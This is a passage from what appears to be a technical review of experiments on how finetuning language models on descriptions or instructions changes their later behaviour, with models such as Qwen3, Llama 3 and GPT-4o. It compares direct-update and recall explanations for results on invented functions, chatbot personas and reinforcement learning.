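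This evidence is limited because the model saw only one wording of the rule, which had also failed for the chatbots. A weak effect could also barely change the score. If training shifted the log-odds by 0.1 nats in the right direction, and the log-odds normally varied between sets by about one nat, the score would rise only to about 0.53.

Training on statements can change a model's behaviour substantially without producing the behaviour they describe. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a maths test fell from 86.5% to 48.5% after it learned 30 facts in sequence, mostly because it stopped marking its final answers in the required format. Training Qwen3-8B on judgements lowered its accuracy on the same test by at most 1.5 points.

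### Practice with other instructions

Cook and colleagues asked whether a model can first learn how instructions relate to behaviour in general, and then pick up new behaviours from instructions alone. They tried two training orders:

- **Practice first.** The model trains on some instructions together with examples of carrying them out. It then trains on new instructions without examples.
- **Instructions first.** The model trains on all the instructions without examples. It then trains on examples for only some of them.

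Both cases test whether the model can carry out instructions it has seen no examples of. Cook and colleagues call the practice-first order a form of implicit meta-learning. Unlike deliberate meta-training, it uses only ordinary gradient steps.

The main task used 200 short Python functions that had invented names and did arithmetic on whole numbers. Half of the functions had 30 examples each, and the rest had none. Other tasks used programming problems from the website Leetcode, three invented ciphers, and 200 artificial grammars for which the model had to write valid sentences. The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, as well as GPT-4o.

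When practice came first, Qwen3-14B carried out the untrained functions correctly 37% of the time on average. Either stage alone had little or no effect. Models did better when they could write out intermediate steps, but sometimes answered correctly without them. On the grammar task they wrote no steps, and practice followed by new grammars still worked far better than either stage alone. Putting the instruction in the prompt was still more reliable than training on it.

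Two further results limit what this shows about ordinary descriptions. Models learned better from code than from equivalent English, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Models could also combine two functions they had learned separately, but only GPT-4o could do so without writing out the steps.

According to the paper's subtitle, an instruction is worth 100 examples. This claim comes from the arithmetic task, where Qwen3-14B learned about as much from one new instruction as from up to 100 examples of the same function. Each instruction appeared five times in training, and the model that learned from examples had also gone through the practice stage. The comparison is fair for a model that has already practised, but it doesn't count the 3,000 practice examples. If each later instruction saved 100 examples, 30 instructions would offset the practice.

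Cook and colleagues explain the practice-first result with the direct-update account. They write that practice makes an instruction's gradient predictive of the update that would teach the behaviour, so a step on the instruction has much the same effect. They did not measure these gradients, and the recall account explains the result equally well, since practice could teach the model to look up the code for a named function and run it.

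The instructions-first order is more informative. When the model learns the test instructions, it has not yet practised carrying out such instructions, so the direct-update account predicts that its behaviour will change little at that point and that later training on other functions will not help much. On the recall account, the model can store the code first and learn to use it afterwards.

Training on the instructions first worked on the arithmetic and grammar tasks, which favours recall. On arithmetic, reinforcement learning in the second stage worked much better than finetuning on examples, which at first mainly led the model to memorise them. On grammars, training on the instructions first gave worse results than practising first. On Leetcode problems, it added little to training on examples alone. The advantage of practising first might support direct updating, but the model may also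 have forgotten some of the instructions during the second stage.

When a further experiment mixed all the training data together, the model needed more copies of each new function to approach the results of practice first. Cook and colleagues suggest that early steps on the code are wasted because the model has not yet learned how code relates to behaviour. The direct-update account would predict this, but the instructions-first results show that such steps are not entirely wasted.

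Practice could come from a different task. After practising on Leetcode problems, GPT-4o was trained on code for the invented ciphers, and it performed more evenly across letter shifts than a model trained on demonstrations that favoured some shifts. Combining the code with those demonstrations worked best, so a description can correct a bias in demonstrations as well as replace them.

### Demonstrations that come after the descriptions

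A description may have little visible effect by itself but change what the model learns later. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, including Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then finetuned the models in seven rounds on answers that did not mention Axolotl. The share of words beginning with vowels in these answers rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last.

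After four rounds, half of the words in GPT-4o's answers began with vowels. A copy that had not been finetuned on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach half. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

The simplest explanation would be a head start. Suppose descriptions raise the log-odds s of a behaviour by a small amount. A step on a demonstration then raises s in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the behaviour. While p is small, this rate is nearly constant, so the head start saves only the few steps that would have produced the same rise. It should also be visible from the first round, but the two GPT-4o models differed significantly only from the fourth. (The rounds are not strictly comparable, because the later ones used more extreme examples.)

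Descriptions could also make each demonstration more effective. Let a be how strongly a question activates the idea of using words that begin with vowels, and b how strongly that idea affects the answer, so that the question affects the answer through this idea with strength s = ab. If a is close to zero, raising b barely changes the answer. But a later training step on a demonstration that changes only a raises s in proportion to b². If the descriptions have raised b from 0.1 to 0.3, each such step has nine times the effect. This direct effect of descriptions would appear only once the model is trained on demonstrations.

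The recall account could also explain this result. The demonstrations might lead the model to treat itself as Axolotl, and it could then retrieve the description and follow it more fully than the examples so far had. GPT-4o did call itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds, before the large change in its answers. The rate then mostly fell, and from the sixth round it was below its starting level, although the behaviour remained. By then the demonstrations may have been enough to maintain the behaviour.

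Imran and colleagues propose two similar explanations. In one, the model silently infers a description from the replies and then the name that goes with it. In the other, training has made the representations of the name and the description similar. They point out that only a model that reasons in steps could identify which chatbot would not have given certain replies. They tested a single behaviour, and the comparison model was not trained on any descriptions. Training on descriptions had made the other models' answers shorter, so a better comparison model would be trained on descriptions of unrelated chatbots.

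Reinforcement learning can turn a much smaller initial difference into a large one. In Berglund and colleagues' film review experiment, models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions earned an average reward of 9.16, compared with 0.95 for models that had not. If German replies earn an extra reward r, the expected extra reward is rp, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is

rp(1 − p)

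While p is small, progress is proportional to p, so the time until German becomes common is proportional to 1/p. A description that raises the log-odds by 2.3 nats makes German ten times as likely and cuts that time to about a tenth. In a run of limited length, this can determine whether the model finds the bonus at all.

The initial rise could come from a direct update or from the model occasionally recalling the description when the prompt names Pangolin. After reinforcement learning, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so by then the behaviour no longer depended on the description. Disabling the stored description at that stage would reveal little, so a more informative test would disable it just before reinforcement learning begins and check whether the model still finds the bonus as quickly.
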